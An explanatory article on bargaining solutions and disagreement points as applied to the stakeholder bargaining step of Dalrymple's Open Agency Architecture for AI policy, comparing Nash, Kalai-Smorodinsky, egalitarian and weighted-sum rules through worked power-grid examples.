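# Bargaining solutions and disagreement points for settling stakeholder conflicts over AI policy

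## The bargaining step in the Open Agency Architecture

Governments, companies and ordinary people want different things from a powerful AI system, and some AI safety researchers would use a bargaining procedure to decide part of what the system does. Bargaining theory, which the mathematician John Nash formalized in 1950, concerns parties who could all gain from a deal but disagree about which deal to make. A *bargaining solution* is a rule for choosing one deal based on what each party wants and what each would get if the talks failed.

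The Open Agency Architecture (OAA), which David "davidad" Dalrymple described in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022), is a plan for building a very capable AI system that includes a bargaining rule. People and AI assistants write a *world model*, a formal description of how the world responds to actions, which human reviewers can read and check. Other AI services, called "elicitors", help *stakeholders* (the people, groups or institutions whose preferences count) state their *desiderata*, their wishes about how the world should go, in the same formal language. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results, searches for *policies*, the rules an AI system uses to choose its actions. A verification program tries to prove bounds on how badly each policy could do, given the world model and the desiderata. A "bargaining solver" then picks a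 policy, and the stakeholders read reports on it and vote on whether to deploy it.

Dalrymple wanted a system that would help end the "acute risk period", the years in which somebody's AI could cause a global catastrophe, and he did not think this required teaching a machine much about human values. He described, in the discussion under his post, a specification that limits the worst outcomes and guarantees a minimum of good ones, such as enough resources for everyone to keep their previous standard of living. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (2023), an explanation of the plan by Gabin Kolly and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie that Dalrymple proofread, gives as examples that the system should not raise people's probability of dying and should not physically hurt them. Kolly and Segerie expect even modest desiderata like these to conflict most of the time.

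### The terms of a bargaining problem

In a hypothetical case, an AI system is to run a regional electricity grid. The hospitals want no outages, and the manufacturers want cheap power. Each side scores the possible outcomes, and the solver works with those scores.

| Outcome | Hospitals | Manufacturers |
|---|---|---|
| Large reserve of spare capacity | 8 | 2 |
| Small reserve | 4 | 7 |
| Small reserve, badly run | 3 | 5 |
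| No reserve | 1 | 9 |
| No agreement | 2 | 1 |

The scores are *utilities*, numbers for how much a stakeholder values an outcome. Their zero and unit are arbitrary, as with temperature scales. If the manufacturers multiplied all their scores by ten, the scores would still represent the same preferences, so the hospitals' 8 doesn't indicate a stronger preference than the manufacturers' 7.

A *lottery over policies* picks a policy at random, with agreed odds. A fair coin toss between the large and the small reserve is worth 6 to the hospitals and 4.5 to the manufacturers, the averages of the two rows. The *feasible set* contains every pair of utilities that some policy or lottery can produce.

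An outcome is *Pareto-optimal* if no change could make one stakeholder better off without making another worse off. *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, a machine-learning paper on agents that serve several principals, applies the same test to policies. The badly run small reserve fails this test because running it well is better for both sides. The other three policies and the coin toss pass.

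The *disagreement point* is the pair of utilities the parties get if they reach no agreement, shown in the last row. A promise to choose a Pareto-optimal policy rules out waste but little else, and it doesn't guarantee that each party does at least as well as it would without an agreement. For example, having no reserve is Pareto-optimal because any change would make the manufacturers worse off, but it gives the hospitals a utility of 1, when they would get 2 without an agreement.

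### The solver and the review vote

Dalrymple described the bargaining solver in one sentence in 2022. The solver computes how much utility each stakeholder would get from deploying each policy and selects "a Pareto-optimal bargaining solution", with randomness from "a verifiable source like drand". Drand is a public service that publishes random numbers anyone can check afterwards. If the solution is a lottery, somebody has to draw the winning policy, and using a public source avoids suspicion that the operator kept drawing until a favourite came up.

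The solver can choose only from the candidates that training supplies. In Dalrymple's design, reinforcement learning looks for policies that do well under various weightings of the desiderata. The mathematical basis for this is a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning* restates. When the principals agree about the probable effects of every policy, any Pareto-optimal policy maximises some fixed weighted sum of their utilities. In the grid example, a heavy weight on the hospitals yields the large reserve, equal weights yield the small one, and a heavy weight on the manufacturers yields none. No set of positive weights yields the badly run version. Changing the weights therefore produces the sensible candidates, and the bargain in effect settles how much each principal's utility counts.

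Dalrymple later dropped Harsanyi's condition. Kolly and Segerie's post has an annex, much of it written by Dalrymple, in which he says that the scheme would take separate goals "and even differing world-models" from the stakeholders and bargain over the resulting policies. The stakeholders then don't have to agree on whose science is right, but each measures its gains by its own model. Suppose the manufacturers' model predicts almost no outages without a reserve, while the hospitals' model predicts many. Each column of the table then rests on a different forecast, and a deal can look good to both sides only because they expect different things from it, in which case at least one of them will be disappointed.

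Dalrymple's world model also complicates bargaining because it is a set of probability distributions, and the verification program uses the worst case. A stakeholder has no single utility for each policy until somebody chooses how to condense the set. If the solver also used the worst case, a coin toss between two policies could be worth more than the average of their values, since the policies might fail in different circumstances. Ordinary bargaining theory assumes that the toss is worth exactly the average. Dalrymple's sentence about the solver does not specify which method the solver would use.

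After the solver proposes a policy, stakeholders review reports on it and on the "status-quo trajectory", the way the world would go without the policy. They then decide whether the policy is ready to deploy, by weighted majority vote or by another method that a weighted majority prefers.

A weighted-majority vote does not fit well with the idea of a bargain. In the textbook problem, the disagreement point matters because each party can refuse, but a weighted majority can deploy a policy over a minority's objection. The solver may still protect the minority if it measures gains from a point that the minority can accept, but the vote adds no further protection. Dalrymple also does not specify what happens after a policy is rejected. If it goes back for another round, a bloc with enough votes could reject good deals in the hope of better ones. If rejection means the status quo, the bloc would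 forgo the gains from those deals, which makes the tactic much less appealing.

How much a party can lose depends on how long the policy runs. Dalrymple suggested that the founding coalition might set a limit of some decades, while Kolly and Segerie mention a week as an example. A party that does badly in a one-week bargain can soon negotiate again, but a result that lasts for decades is closer to a constitution.

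### Why bargain

Dalrymple's main argument, made in the annex, is that developers and governments that might otherwise race each other are more likely to join a common project if they have a credible account of who will control its result and why every member would gain compared with the status quo. He adds that the decision-makers must believe the race carries a real chance of catastrophe even for its winner. The argument depends heavily on that belief, because a government that expects to win safely puts a high value on having no agreement and will find few deals better. Dalrymple was more optimistic than some that the belief was already widespread.

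Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the research programme he went on to direct at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), put the same thought as a game. Each player chooses whether to commit to a long period of using superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative safety guarantees. Whether the commitment is rational depends on how long the period must last and on how much of the profit from unconstrained AI the players can earn in the meantime. He hoped for less than 15 years and more than 5 per cent, which he thought could make possible a "cooperative Nash equilibrium", a state in which no player gains by changing its own choice. (That concept shares Nash's name with his bargaining solution and is a different thing.)

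In the second version of *Safeguarded AI* (2026), Dalrymple's successor, Nora Ammann, judges that timely international consensus on such a workflow has become less likely. She still lists "quantitative bargaining solutions" among the programme's research interests.

Bargaining also removes the need for the parties to agree on one theory of value. Some earlier alignment proposals asked an AI system to work out what humanity as a whole would want if it knew more and thought longer, an idea known as coherent extrapolated volition. Dalrymple said he was not aiming for that. A bargaining procedure needs each stakeholder's own ranking of the outcomes, but no verdict on who is right. However, someone must still make moral judgments in choosing the stakeholders and the bargaining rule.

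The remaining argument is fairness. In the annex, Dalrymple observes that a government imposing an OAA-style scheme could defend it as fair or beneficial to the public, as well as safe. Dalrymple (2023) went further a few months later in *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them*, writing that there is an ethical obligation to propose plans "as close as possible to fair Pareto improvements for all citizens". A Pareto improvement makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. He added the practical reason that engineers and governments need to feel good about the work and to cooperate "without hiding their goals".

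In that formulation, Dalrymple wants the outcome to be an improvement both by the citizens' own lights and "from a depersonalized well-being perspective", but stated utilities capture only the first. If a stakeholder sincerely asks for something that damages its own members, the solver will count the damage as a gain. "All citizens" is also a much larger group than the one in the 2022 post, where Dalrymple hypothesized that switching to his strategy could benefit every member of an "implementation-adequate coalition", meaning one able to carry out the plan. A deal can be excellent for every member of such a coalition but bad for everybody outside it.

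### Which solution, and measured from where

Neither the body of the 2022 post nor the discussion beneath it mentions Nash's solution, any other bargaining solution, or a disagreement point. The status quo appears in the reports for the review vote, but Dalrymple does not connect it to the solver or present it as the disagreement point.

*Roadmap for a collaborative prototype of an Open Agency Architecture* (May 2023), by Deger Turan, Tantum Collins and colleagues including Dalrymple, called "automated Nash bargaining" a promising way to reach a group decision. Nash's solution picks the feasible outcome that maximises the product of the stakeholders' gains over the disagreement point. In the roadmap, one program lists the Pareto-optimal decisions, or a representative sample of them, and another creates a lottery over them by choosing the probabilities that maximise Nash's product. Dalrymple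 had already written code for two parties, but for more than two the team only intended to explore generalisations.

The disagreement point in that code was "Random Dictator", and Dalrymple's August 2023 list again pairs it with Nash's solution. A random draw selects one stakeholder to decide alone, so each party's fallback is what it can expect from the draw. On the grid, the hospitals would choose the large reserve and the manufacturers would choose none, so the fallback is worth 4.5 to the hospitals and 5.5 to the manufacturers, compared with 2 and 1 in the table. With these higher fallbacks, no single policy is better than the fallback for both sides, and only certain lotteries are.

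A commenter on the August list objected that this baseline rewards malice. If a few fanatics would use their turn as dictator to have a powerful AI torture everyone they regard as a heretic, the rest would concede a great deal to avoid the risk. Dalrymple replied that the dictator may choose only among Pareto improvements over a world with "no superintelligence", which rules out torture because it would make the victims worse off. The commenter answered that people who think heretics must suffer would consider any world that treats heretics better to be worse, and that two such people with opposite ideas of who the heretics are would leave no Pareto improvements.

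The clarification affects the fallback as well as the treatment of fanatics. If "no agreement" on the grid stands for the world without the AI system, having no reserve is ruled out, because it leaves the hospitals below 2. If each dictator must name a single policy, the manufacturers now name the small reserve, and the fallback becomes 6 for the hospitals and 4.5 for the manufacturers. That point is already Pareto-optimal, so the choice of baseline settles the outcome and leaves nothing to bargain over.

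### A political bargain in place of alignment

For Kolly and Segerie the bargaining step is one of the plan's main weaknesses. Their heading for the objection is "Political bargain in place of outer alignment". *Outer alignment* is the problem of giving an AI system an objective that captures what people actually want. In the OAA, they point out, the objective would instead come out of negotiations, and a formal solver at the end does not make those negotiations easy to organise. They ask:

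- Who would the stakeholders be? Their candidates include countries, religions, ethnicities, companies, generations and people who do not yet exist.
- How would each be represented?
- How much weight would each have?
- How would anyone evaluate each stakeholder's losses and gains in each scenario?

The answers to these questions determine nearly everything the solver takes as given, including the parties, the preferences entered on their behalf, the weights, and the numbers in a table like the one above. If the answers are bad, even a provably correct solver can return a bad policy. Some parties also cannot answer for themselves. A company can hire people to state its desiderata, but future generations depend entirely on whoever speaks for them. Kolly and Segerie are somewhat reassured by the hope that most stakeholders would put humanity's survival first and by the plan's provision for testers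 who look for harmful desiderata, but they still call the approach's robustness uncertain.

Dalrymple accepts part of the charge. In the discussion of his 2022 post, he wrote that he would not object if critics said the architecture "routes around" the central problem, provided they meant the problem of building a system to which humanity could happily defer forever. He saw the OAA as a compromise for a period of short timelines and insufficient theory, and thought something more ambitious would have to follow in the long run. The strength of this defence again depends on the time limit. Rough answers to the four questions are good enough for a bargain over a narrow set of safety conditions that can be revised every few weeks. But Kolly and Segerie worry that the policy would meanwhile be carrying out an intervention large enough to end the acute risk period, and they think relying on a partial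 specification for decades could be risky.

Dalrymple shared the concern about weights. He cautions in his annex that imposing the architecture is not enough and that its advocates must also say "something substantive about who gets to be high-bargaining-power stakeholders". He mentions citizens' assemblies and elected representatives as possibilities but does not choose between them. The quoted phrase implies that some stakeholders will have more bargaining power than others, which fits poorly with fair improvements for all citizens unless the powerful ones are accountable to everyone else. The annex's roadmap lists a "fleshed out" bargaining mechanism among the things still needed before AI laboratories could make formal commitments to the plan, a stage he placed in late 2024 or 2025.

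## Axioms for Nash's solution and its rivals

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, wrote down a few conditions, or *axioms*, that a reasonable settlement should meet. He proved that only one rule meets them all, which is to choose the settlement that maximizes the product of people's gains. Much of the later theory consists of replacing one of his axioms with another and working out which rule follows.

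### The formal problem

A bargaining problem among n stakeholders is a pair (S, d), where S is the feasible set and d = (d₁, …, dₙ) is the disagreement point. A bargaining solution is a function that maps each such pair to one point of S. Nash treated the case of two people, assuming that they were rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's preferences, and that both could gain from a deal.

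In this invented example, an AI system will run a power grid for an operator, A, and the households it serves, B. Training has produced three candidate policies.

| Outcome | Operator A | Households B |
|---|---|---|
| Policy P | 12 | 0 |
| Policy Q | 6 | 4 |
| Policy R | 0 | 5 |
| No agreement | 0 | 0 |

Lotteries between policies add outcomes that no single policy gives. An even chance of P or Q is worth 9 to the operator and 2 to the households, and other odds give the other points on the straight line from (12, 0) to (6, 4). Lotteries make the feasible set *convex*, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The set is a four-sided figure, and its Pareto-optimal edge runs from P through Q to R.

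Convexity depends on the assumption that a lottery is worth the average of its prizes, and scoring a lottery by its worst prize would violate that assumption. People might also refuse to let a coin toss decide whether they have electricity. In *Fair Bargains*, Mariotti lists unwillingness to randomise among the reasons a real feasible set may not be convex.

Only the utilities in a dispute affect its solution, a property called *welfarism*. A dispute over electricity and a dispute over hospital beds get the same solution if their utilities match. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, notes that critics have attacked welfarism and that every rule in his survey has it. De Clippel (2009), in *Axiomatic Bargaining on Economic Environments with Lotteries*, restated Nash's axioms for economic settings, outside the space of utilities. He recovered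 Nash's result only by adding the condition that preferences over unavailable outcomes make no difference. Welfarism means that the OAA's solver will ignore a stakeholder's concern for rights, or for how a decision was made, unless the stakeholder writes that concern into its desiderata.

### Four axioms and a product

Nash's axioms are:

- **Pareto optimality.** The chosen outcome must be Pareto-optimal. (Nash's own version rules out only outcomes that both parties could improve on.)
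- **Symmetry.** If the problem looks the same after the parties swap places, they get equal utilities.
- **Independence of utility scale.** Changing the zero or the unit of somebody's utility changes the numbers but not the policy.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** If some options disappear but the chosen outcome is still available, it remains the choice.

The only rule that satisfies all four considers the outcomes that leave nobody below the disagreement point and picks the one with the largest product of gains:

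(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂) × … × (uₙ − dₙ)

Here uᵢ is stakeholder i's utility from the outcome. Without the symmetry axiom, the others also allow an exponent on each gain, which acts as a bargaining weight. On the grid, Q has a product of 6 × 4 = 24, while P and R each have a product of 0 because one side gains nothing. No lottery has a higher product than Q. The even chance of P or Q, for example, has a product of 9 × 2 = 18.

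The proof for two parties takes five steps, and the grid can serve as an illustration.

1. *One point has the largest product.* The feasible set is bounded and includes its own edges, so a largest product exists. If two different points tied for it, an even lottery between them would have a larger product still, so there is no tie.
2. *Rescale.* Measure utilities from the disagreement point and choose units that put the best point at (1, 1). On the grid, dividing A's numbers by 6 and B's by 4 moves P to (2, 0), Q to (1, 1) and R to (0, 1.25). Independence of utility scale permits this.
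3. *No feasible point now adds up to more than 2.* If one did, a lottery with a small chance of that point and a large chance of (1, 1) would have a product above 1, which contradicts the first step.
4. *Solve a larger, symmetric problem.* Draw a square around the feasible set, with one side on the line where utilities add up to 2 and with both parties in identical positions. Symmetry requires equal utilities and Pareto optimality requires a point on the line, which leaves only (1, 1).
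5. *Return to the real problem.* The real feasible set lies inside the square and contains (1, 1). By independence of irrelevant alternatives, (1, 1) is its solution too.

The argument is the same for n stakeholders, with n in place of 2. It depends heavily on the last step, which derives the solution of a real dispute from the solution of an imaginary one with many options that no stakeholder has.

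Nash's solution does not require Pareto optimality as an axiom. *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem* (Roth, 1977) replaces it with the requirement that each party end up above the disagreement point, and obtains the same solution. Suppose a rule chose some outcome z when a better one, t, was available. Shrinking both parties' utilities until t lands on z gives a smaller problem that still contains z. Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires the rule to choose z again, but independence of utility scale requires the choice to shrink with the utilities, so the rule can't satisfy both. A rule that obeys both axioms and gives every stakeholder some gain is therefore efficient, even if the stakeholders insist only on the gain.

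Nash illustrated the solution with two people, Bill and Jack, who own nine objects between them and have no money. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife. On the utilities in Nash's table, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. That doesn't mean Bill did better, since each person's utility is measured on a separate scale. If they could also trade money, and each person's utility rose in proportion to the money he received, the solution would give them equal profits in cash.

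### Four answers for one grid

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, characterised a different rule with a different set of four axioms. The rule gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain without pushing anyone below the disagreement point, and makes that fraction as large as possible. On the grid, the maximum gains are 12 for the operator and 5 for the households. The fraction is 8/13, or about 62 per cent, and the outcome is about (7.38, 3.08).

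The egalitarian solution gives everyone the same absolute gain, about 4.29 each. A *sum-maximising* rule, which economists usually call utilitarian, picks P because its total utility is 12, compared with 10 for Q and 5 for R, even though the households get nothing.

If the households report the same preferences in units half the size, all their numbers double. P becomes (12, 0), Q becomes (6, 8) and R becomes (0, 10).

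| Rule | Original units | B's numbers doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | (6, 4): Q | (6, 8): Q |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | (7.38, 3.08): P 23%, Q 77% | (7.38, 6.15): the same lottery |
| Egalitarian | (4.29, 4.29): Q 71%, R 29% | (6.86, 6.86): P 14%, Q 86% |
| Largest sum | (12, 0): P | (6, 8): Q |

Nash's solution still selects Q, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution still selects the same lottery. The largest sum moves from P to Q, so the households go from getting nothing to getting a good deal just by doubling their utility numbers. The egalitarian solution gives them less than before. Their 6.86 is worth only 3.43 in the old units, because the larger numbers make them seem better off than they are.

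This is the main attraction of Nash's solution for something like the OAA. There is no agreed way to compare a unit of a government's utility with a unit of a hospital's, so if a rule needs that comparison, its results depend on whoever sets the exchange rate. Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, points out that adding or equating utilities makes sense where they represent willingness to pay, measured on a common scale. That would suit the division of a sum of money, but for AI policy it would give rich stakeholders larger numbers for the same strength of feeling.

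One drawback of Nash's solution is that it can't take into account how much one person gains compared with another. Mariotti imagines two neighbours, one who wants to play the trumpet and one who wants to play the drums. If an arbitrator knew that the trumpeter would get twice as much out of playing, the arbitrator ought to use that knowledge in deciding how much each may disturb the other. Mariotti thinks such comparisons are meaningful but very hard to make in practice, which seems about right for the stakeholders of an AI system as well.

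The utility numbers do reflect each party's attitude to risk. Kıbrıs gives the example of the European Union and a candidate country negotiating a tariff between 0 and 1 on the Union's goods, where the candidate prefers a high tariff. If each side's utility is proportional to what it gets, Nash's solution is a tariff of one half. If the candidate's utility is instead the square root of the tariff, it ranks the tariffs the same way but is more averse to gambles. Nash's solution then falls to one third and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution to 0.38. Under either rule, a party in two-party bargaining does better when its opponent is more cautious. Households that dread a gamble over their electricity would tend to get less than households that don't, and it is hard to see why that is fair.

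### The dispute over irrelevant alternatives

Independence of irrelevant alternatives has certainly been the most criticized of Nash's four axioms. *Stability, Fairness and random walks* (2017) describes the other three as having "essentially gone unchallenged", which is too strong, since the egalitarian solution abandons one of them. Thomson (2022), in *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining*, notes that Nash's 1950 paper gave the axiom no name and that Nash had misgivings about it by 1953. Thomson prefers the neutral term "contraction independence", because calling the excluded options irrelevant assumes the point in dispute.

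R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa objected in 1957 that the options that disappear may all have favoured the same party. Suppose a new law forbids P, which lowers the operator's best possible result from 12 to the 6 it gets at Q. Nash's solution is Q before and after the law, so the operator now gets its maximum while the households still get less than their maximum of 5. The law moves the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution to (5, 4.17).

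Kalai and Smorodinsky argued that a party should not lose when its prospects improve and the other party's largest possible gain stays the same. Nash's solution can violate this condition, called *individual monotonicity*. Suppose engineers find a fourth policy, V, worth (10, 3). For any given utility to the operator, the households can now get at least as much as before, and sometimes more. With the operator at 9, for instance, the households' best result rises from 2 to 3.25. But V has the highest product, 30, so Nash's solution moves from Q to V and the households drop from 4 to 3. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution both sides gain, and the outcome moves from (7.38, 3.08) to (8.25, 3.44).

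A defender of Nash's solution can acknowledge the households' loss and explain it. The operator's gain grows by two thirds while the households' shrinks by a quarter, and under a rule based on the product of the gains, any trade is acceptable if the proportional gain outweighs the proportional loss. Defenders of the two solutions disagree mainly about whether that is reasonable.

Nash defended the axiom as a matter of consistency. If two rational people would agree on a certain outcome when every outcome is available, they should be willing to promise in advance not to pursue some of the others, and that promise leaves them with the smaller problem. The argument is fairly persuasive about what two people would agree to, but it doesn't answer Luce and Raiffa, who could say that the operator should never make that promise without getting something in return.

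Game theorists have also supported Nash's solution by modelling the talks themselves. In Ariel Rubinstein's alternating-offers game, two players take turns proposing a division of some good until one accepts, and both lose from delay. Ken Binmore, Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky showed that the outcome approaches Nash's solution as the players become more patient. Kıbrıs reports this result along with a game by Hervé Moulin that leads to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, so which solution the players reach depends on the rules of the talks. A prediction of what patient bargainers would do also gives only limited support for using Nash's solution in a solver that acts more like an arbitrator. Mariotti quotes Binmore's view that it is a misunderstanding to read Nash's axioms as criteria for fair arbitration.

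Mariotti agrees with Binmore about the axioms but defends the solution as fair on other grounds. He replaces independence of irrelevant alternatives with the *Suppes-Sen principle*, which compares outcomes without regard to who gets what. An outcome is unfair by this test if another feasible outcome would be better for both parties, either as it stands or with their payoffs swapped.

The Kalai-Smorodinsky outcome on the grid can fail this test. Suppose one unit of the households' utility is worth 1.9 units of the operator's, although the arbitrator doesn't know it. On the common scale, the Kalai-Smorodinsky outcome gives the operator 7.38 and the households 5.85, while Q gives the operator 6 and the households 7.6. Q gives more both to whichever party is better off (7.6 against 7.38) and to whichever is worse off (6 against 5.85). Nash's solution passes the test at every exchange rate, because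 any outcome that beat it in this way would have a larger product, and Nash's solution already maximizes the product. Mariotti proves that no other scale-independent rule always passes, and his result holds even where lotteries are unavailable.

This is probably the best case for Nash's solution as a fair rule, but it assumes that comparisons between people have true answers that the arbitrator cannot find out. Someone who thinks these comparisons are meaningless has no reason to worry about the 1.9.

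The axiom also matters in practice for the OAA, because the solver chooses from whatever candidates the training process supplies. If the list contains only Q and R, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is (5, 4.17), and adding P moves it to (7.38, 3.08). An operator with influence over the training would therefore have good reason to get an extreme policy onto the list. Nash's solution stays at Q in both cases, so it is harder to shift this way, but it isn't immune. If P were worth 20 to the operator instead of 12, a lottery between P and Q worth (10, 2.86) would have a larger product than Q.

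### Three or more stakeholders

Nash's solution extends easily to any number of parties, but the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution does not. Roth (1979), in *An Impossibility Result Concerning n-Person Bargaining Games*, gives a case with three parties and two policies. The parties' payoffs are (0, 1, 1) under one policy, (1, 0, 1) under the other, and (0, 0, 0) if they don't agree. Each party's largest possible gain is 1, and the third party gets it under either policy. A fair coin toss between the policies would give (½, ½, 1) on average, which looks like an obvious settlement. But the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution has to give all three the same fraction of their maximum gain, and the only feasible point that does so is (0, 0, 0), the same outcome as no agreement.

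If the parties can throw utility away, the rule gives (½, ½, ½) instead. That is less absurd, but the third party gets only half of what it could have had, and nobody else benefits.

Roth proved that with three or more parties, no rule combines Pareto optimality, symmetry and even a weak form of monotonicity, under which nobody loses if the feasible set grows while everyone's largest possible gain stays the same. In a three-party example, each party can gain at most 1, and every Pareto-optimal outcome gives the third party 1. If the feasible set grows to include every combination of utilities between 0 and 1 that adds up to at most 2, the maximum gains are unchanged, so monotonicity requires that the third party still get at least 1. But the larger problem is symmetric, so a symmetric, Pareto-optimal rule has to give each party 2/3.

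Roth's theorem also weakens the 1975 objection to Nash's solution. In the grid example, the households could complain that Nash's solution left them worse off after a discovery that should have helped them, and they could point to a rule that avoided this. But when many stakeholders bargain, every symmetric and Pareto-optimal rule will sometimes leave a party worse off in this way. More monotonicity is still desirable, but Nash's solution is no longer unusual in violating it.

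Imai (1983) defended the Kalai-Smorodinsky approach in *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution*. A *lexicographic maxmin* rule raises the smallest fraction as far as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. In Roth's case, it stops at ½ for the first two parties and then lets the third rise to 1, which is the coin toss. Imai's solution is efficient, symmetric and independent of utility scale for any number of parties. He requires monotonicity only between problems that are comparable in a particular sense, and restores a limited independence of irrelevant alternatives that applies when the parties' largest possible gains stay the same. This seems to be the version of the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution worth considering for a solver with dozens of stakeholders.

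Designers who want full monotonicity can have it if they accept comparisons of utility between people. *Monotonic Solutions to General Cooperative Games* (Samet and Kalai, 1985) shows that, given some other weak axioms, the egalitarian solutions are the only monotonic ones. But the egalitarian solution can also be wasteful. In Roth's case it too gives (0, 0, 0), or (½, ½, ½) if the parties can throw utility away.

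| Property | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky | Egalitarian | Largest sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto-optimal | Yes | With two parties; not always with more | Not always | Yes |
| Same policy after a change of units | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Independent of irrelevant alternatives | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nobody loses when options grow but maximum gains do not | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nobody ends up below the disagreement point | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

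One argument for Nash's solution holds only with two parties. Rachmilevitch reports that, in that case, Nash's solution is the only continuous, scale-independent rule that always gives each side at least the smaller of its egalitarian and sum-maximising results. With the households' numbers doubled, their egalitarian result is 6.86 and their sum-maximising result is 8. Nash's solution gives them 8, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives them only 6.15. With three or more parties, no scale-independent rule can guarantee this minimum. Hart points out in *Axiomatic Approaches to Coalitional Bargaining* that the multi-party versions also allow only a unanimous deal or no deal, although some of the parties may be able to reach an agreement without the rest.

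### Harsanyi's argument for a weighted sum

Harsanyi's 1955 aggregation theorem, which underlies the OAA's search for candidate policies, also supports choosing among them by a weighted sum of utilities instead of a product. Suppose the stakeholders agree about probabilities, the group and each stakeholder value lotteries at their expected utility, and the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every stakeholder is. Harsanyi proved that the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the stakeholders' utilities. If the group also favours any change that helps somebody and hurts nobody, all the weights can be positive. The idea behind the proof is that the group's utility can depend only on the stakeholders' utilities, and a function that preserves expected values in every lottery must be linear.

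Nash's product is not linear, so a group that used it to rank lotteries would violate Harsanyi's conditions. On the grid, P and R both have a product of 0. A group that valued lotteries at their average would also assign 0 to a coin toss between them. But the toss gives expected utilities of (6, 2.5), with a product of 15, so a group that ranked lotteries by the product would place it far above either policy. If the coin then landed on P, that group would prefer tossing it again to accepting P.

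Defenders of Nash can reply that the coin toss is better because it gives both sides a chance. Nash allowed a fair bargain to use "a probability method to decide who is to gain in the end". The parties choose once, before the draw, and then have to keep to the result. On this view, Harsanyi's mistake is to require a group of people with different aims to behave like a single person. This position is respectable, but it depends on the commitment still holding after the loser has seen the result.

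Harsanyi's side has a stronger argument when there are many decisions. Suppose the operator and the households face two choices, and each party's utilities add up across them. In the first, either the operator gains 10 or the households gain 1, and in the second, either the operator gains 1 or the households gain 10. If they bargain over each choice separately, Nash's solution is a fair coin toss both times, and each side expects 5.5 in total. A group with fixed, equal weights would favor the operator in the first choice and the households in the second, so each would gain 10.

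The defence is to bargain over both choices together, in which case Nash's solution also gives 10 each. The OAA does something like this, since its solver picks a whole policy instead of individual actions. But this allows trades only within the period the policy covers. The one-week bargains that Kolly and Segerie mention would rule out any exchange in which one party wins this month and the other wins next year.

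The theorem does not determine the weights. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, studies how agents with different values could compromise without communicating. He too finds that Pareto optimality requires them all to maximise the same weighted sum, which is compatible with Nash's solution. On the grid, Q has the largest weighted sum whenever a unit of the households' utility is given between 1.5 and 6 times the weight of a unit of the operator's. Nash's solution implies a ratio of 1.5, because it weights each party in inverse proportion to its gain. When the engineers discover V, the implied ratio rises to 3.3. Harsanyi's group would set its weights beforehand and keep them whatever the engineers found.

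One way to choose a compromise is to put everybody's utilities on a standard scale, for example from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best, and then add them. Treutlein argues against this method because it can leave some agents worse off than with no compromise. With three stakeholders, a policy that gives two of them their best outcome and the third its worst scores 2, and beats a policy that does the reverse, which scores 1. The third stakeholder may well be better off with no agreement, in which case it has no reason to join. Restricting the sum to outcomes above the disagreement point fixes that problem, but the choice of scale still determines how the gains are shared.

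Rachmilevitch recounts that Harsanyi showed in 1959 that one can always rescale the utilities so that Nash's solution, the egalitarian solution and the outcome with the largest sum coincide. On the grid, multiplying the households' numbers by 1.5 puts Q at (6, 6), with equal gains and a total of 12, which P matches and no outcome exceeds. One could therefore use Nash's solution to find weights for parties who have none, and then hold those weights fixed for later decisions. Treutlein suggests that agents who cannot talk to each other might converge on Nash's solution as a natural meeting point. Stakeholders who can talk could negotiate the weights directly, but they would need some way to settle that negotiation.

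## Theory of the disagreement point and of threats

Nash's solution measures each party's gains from the disagreement point, so who gets what depends heavily on what "no agreement" means. For an AI deployment, it could mean that the world carries on as it is, that a dangerous race continues, or that nobody builds the system. Parties can also change the disagreement point by threatening to do damage if the talks fail, but Nash's 1950 theory leaves out such threats.

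### How a better fallback pays

In the second grid example, policies P, Q and R are worth (12, 0), (6, 4) and (0, 5) to the operator, A, and the households, B, and Nash's solution from (0, 0) is Q. Suppose the operator has a profitable contract that it keeps if the talks fail, which raises its fallback to 4 and leaves the households' at 0. The Nash outcome moves to about (8, 2.67), a lottery that selects P with probability 1/3 and Q with probability 2/3. The households lose a third of their utility, although the policies haven't changed.

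Between P and Q the Pareto-optimal edge is a straight line. On a straight edge, each party ends up halfway between its own fallback and the most it could get with the other party at its fallback. For the operator, that is halfway between 4 and 12. If the disagreement point is (a, b) and the solution falls on this edge, the outcome is:

A gets 6 + a/2 − 3b/4

B gets 4 + b/2 − a/3

If the operator's fallback rises by one unit, the operator therefore gains half a unit and the households lose a third of a unit. If the households' fallback rises by one unit, they gain half a unit and the operator loses three quarters of a unit. Near a corner of the feasible set, a change in a fallback may not move the solution. For example, the households' fallback could rise from 0 to 3 and the solution would stay at Q, because beyond Q the operator would have to give up six units for each unit the households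 gained.

### Five meanings of "no agreement"

The table shows Nash's solution for the grid under five baselines. The fallback figures are invented, except in the last row, where they follow from the policies.

| Baseline | Disagreement point | Nash outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No deployment | (0, 0) | (6, 4) |
| Status quo that already suits the operator | (4, 0) | (8, 2.67) |
| Continued race, 20% chance of disaster | (−12, −12) | (9, 2) |
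| Continued race, 40% chance of disaster | (−24, −24) | (12, 0) |
| Guaranteed minimum of 4 for the households | (0, 4) | (3, 4.5) |
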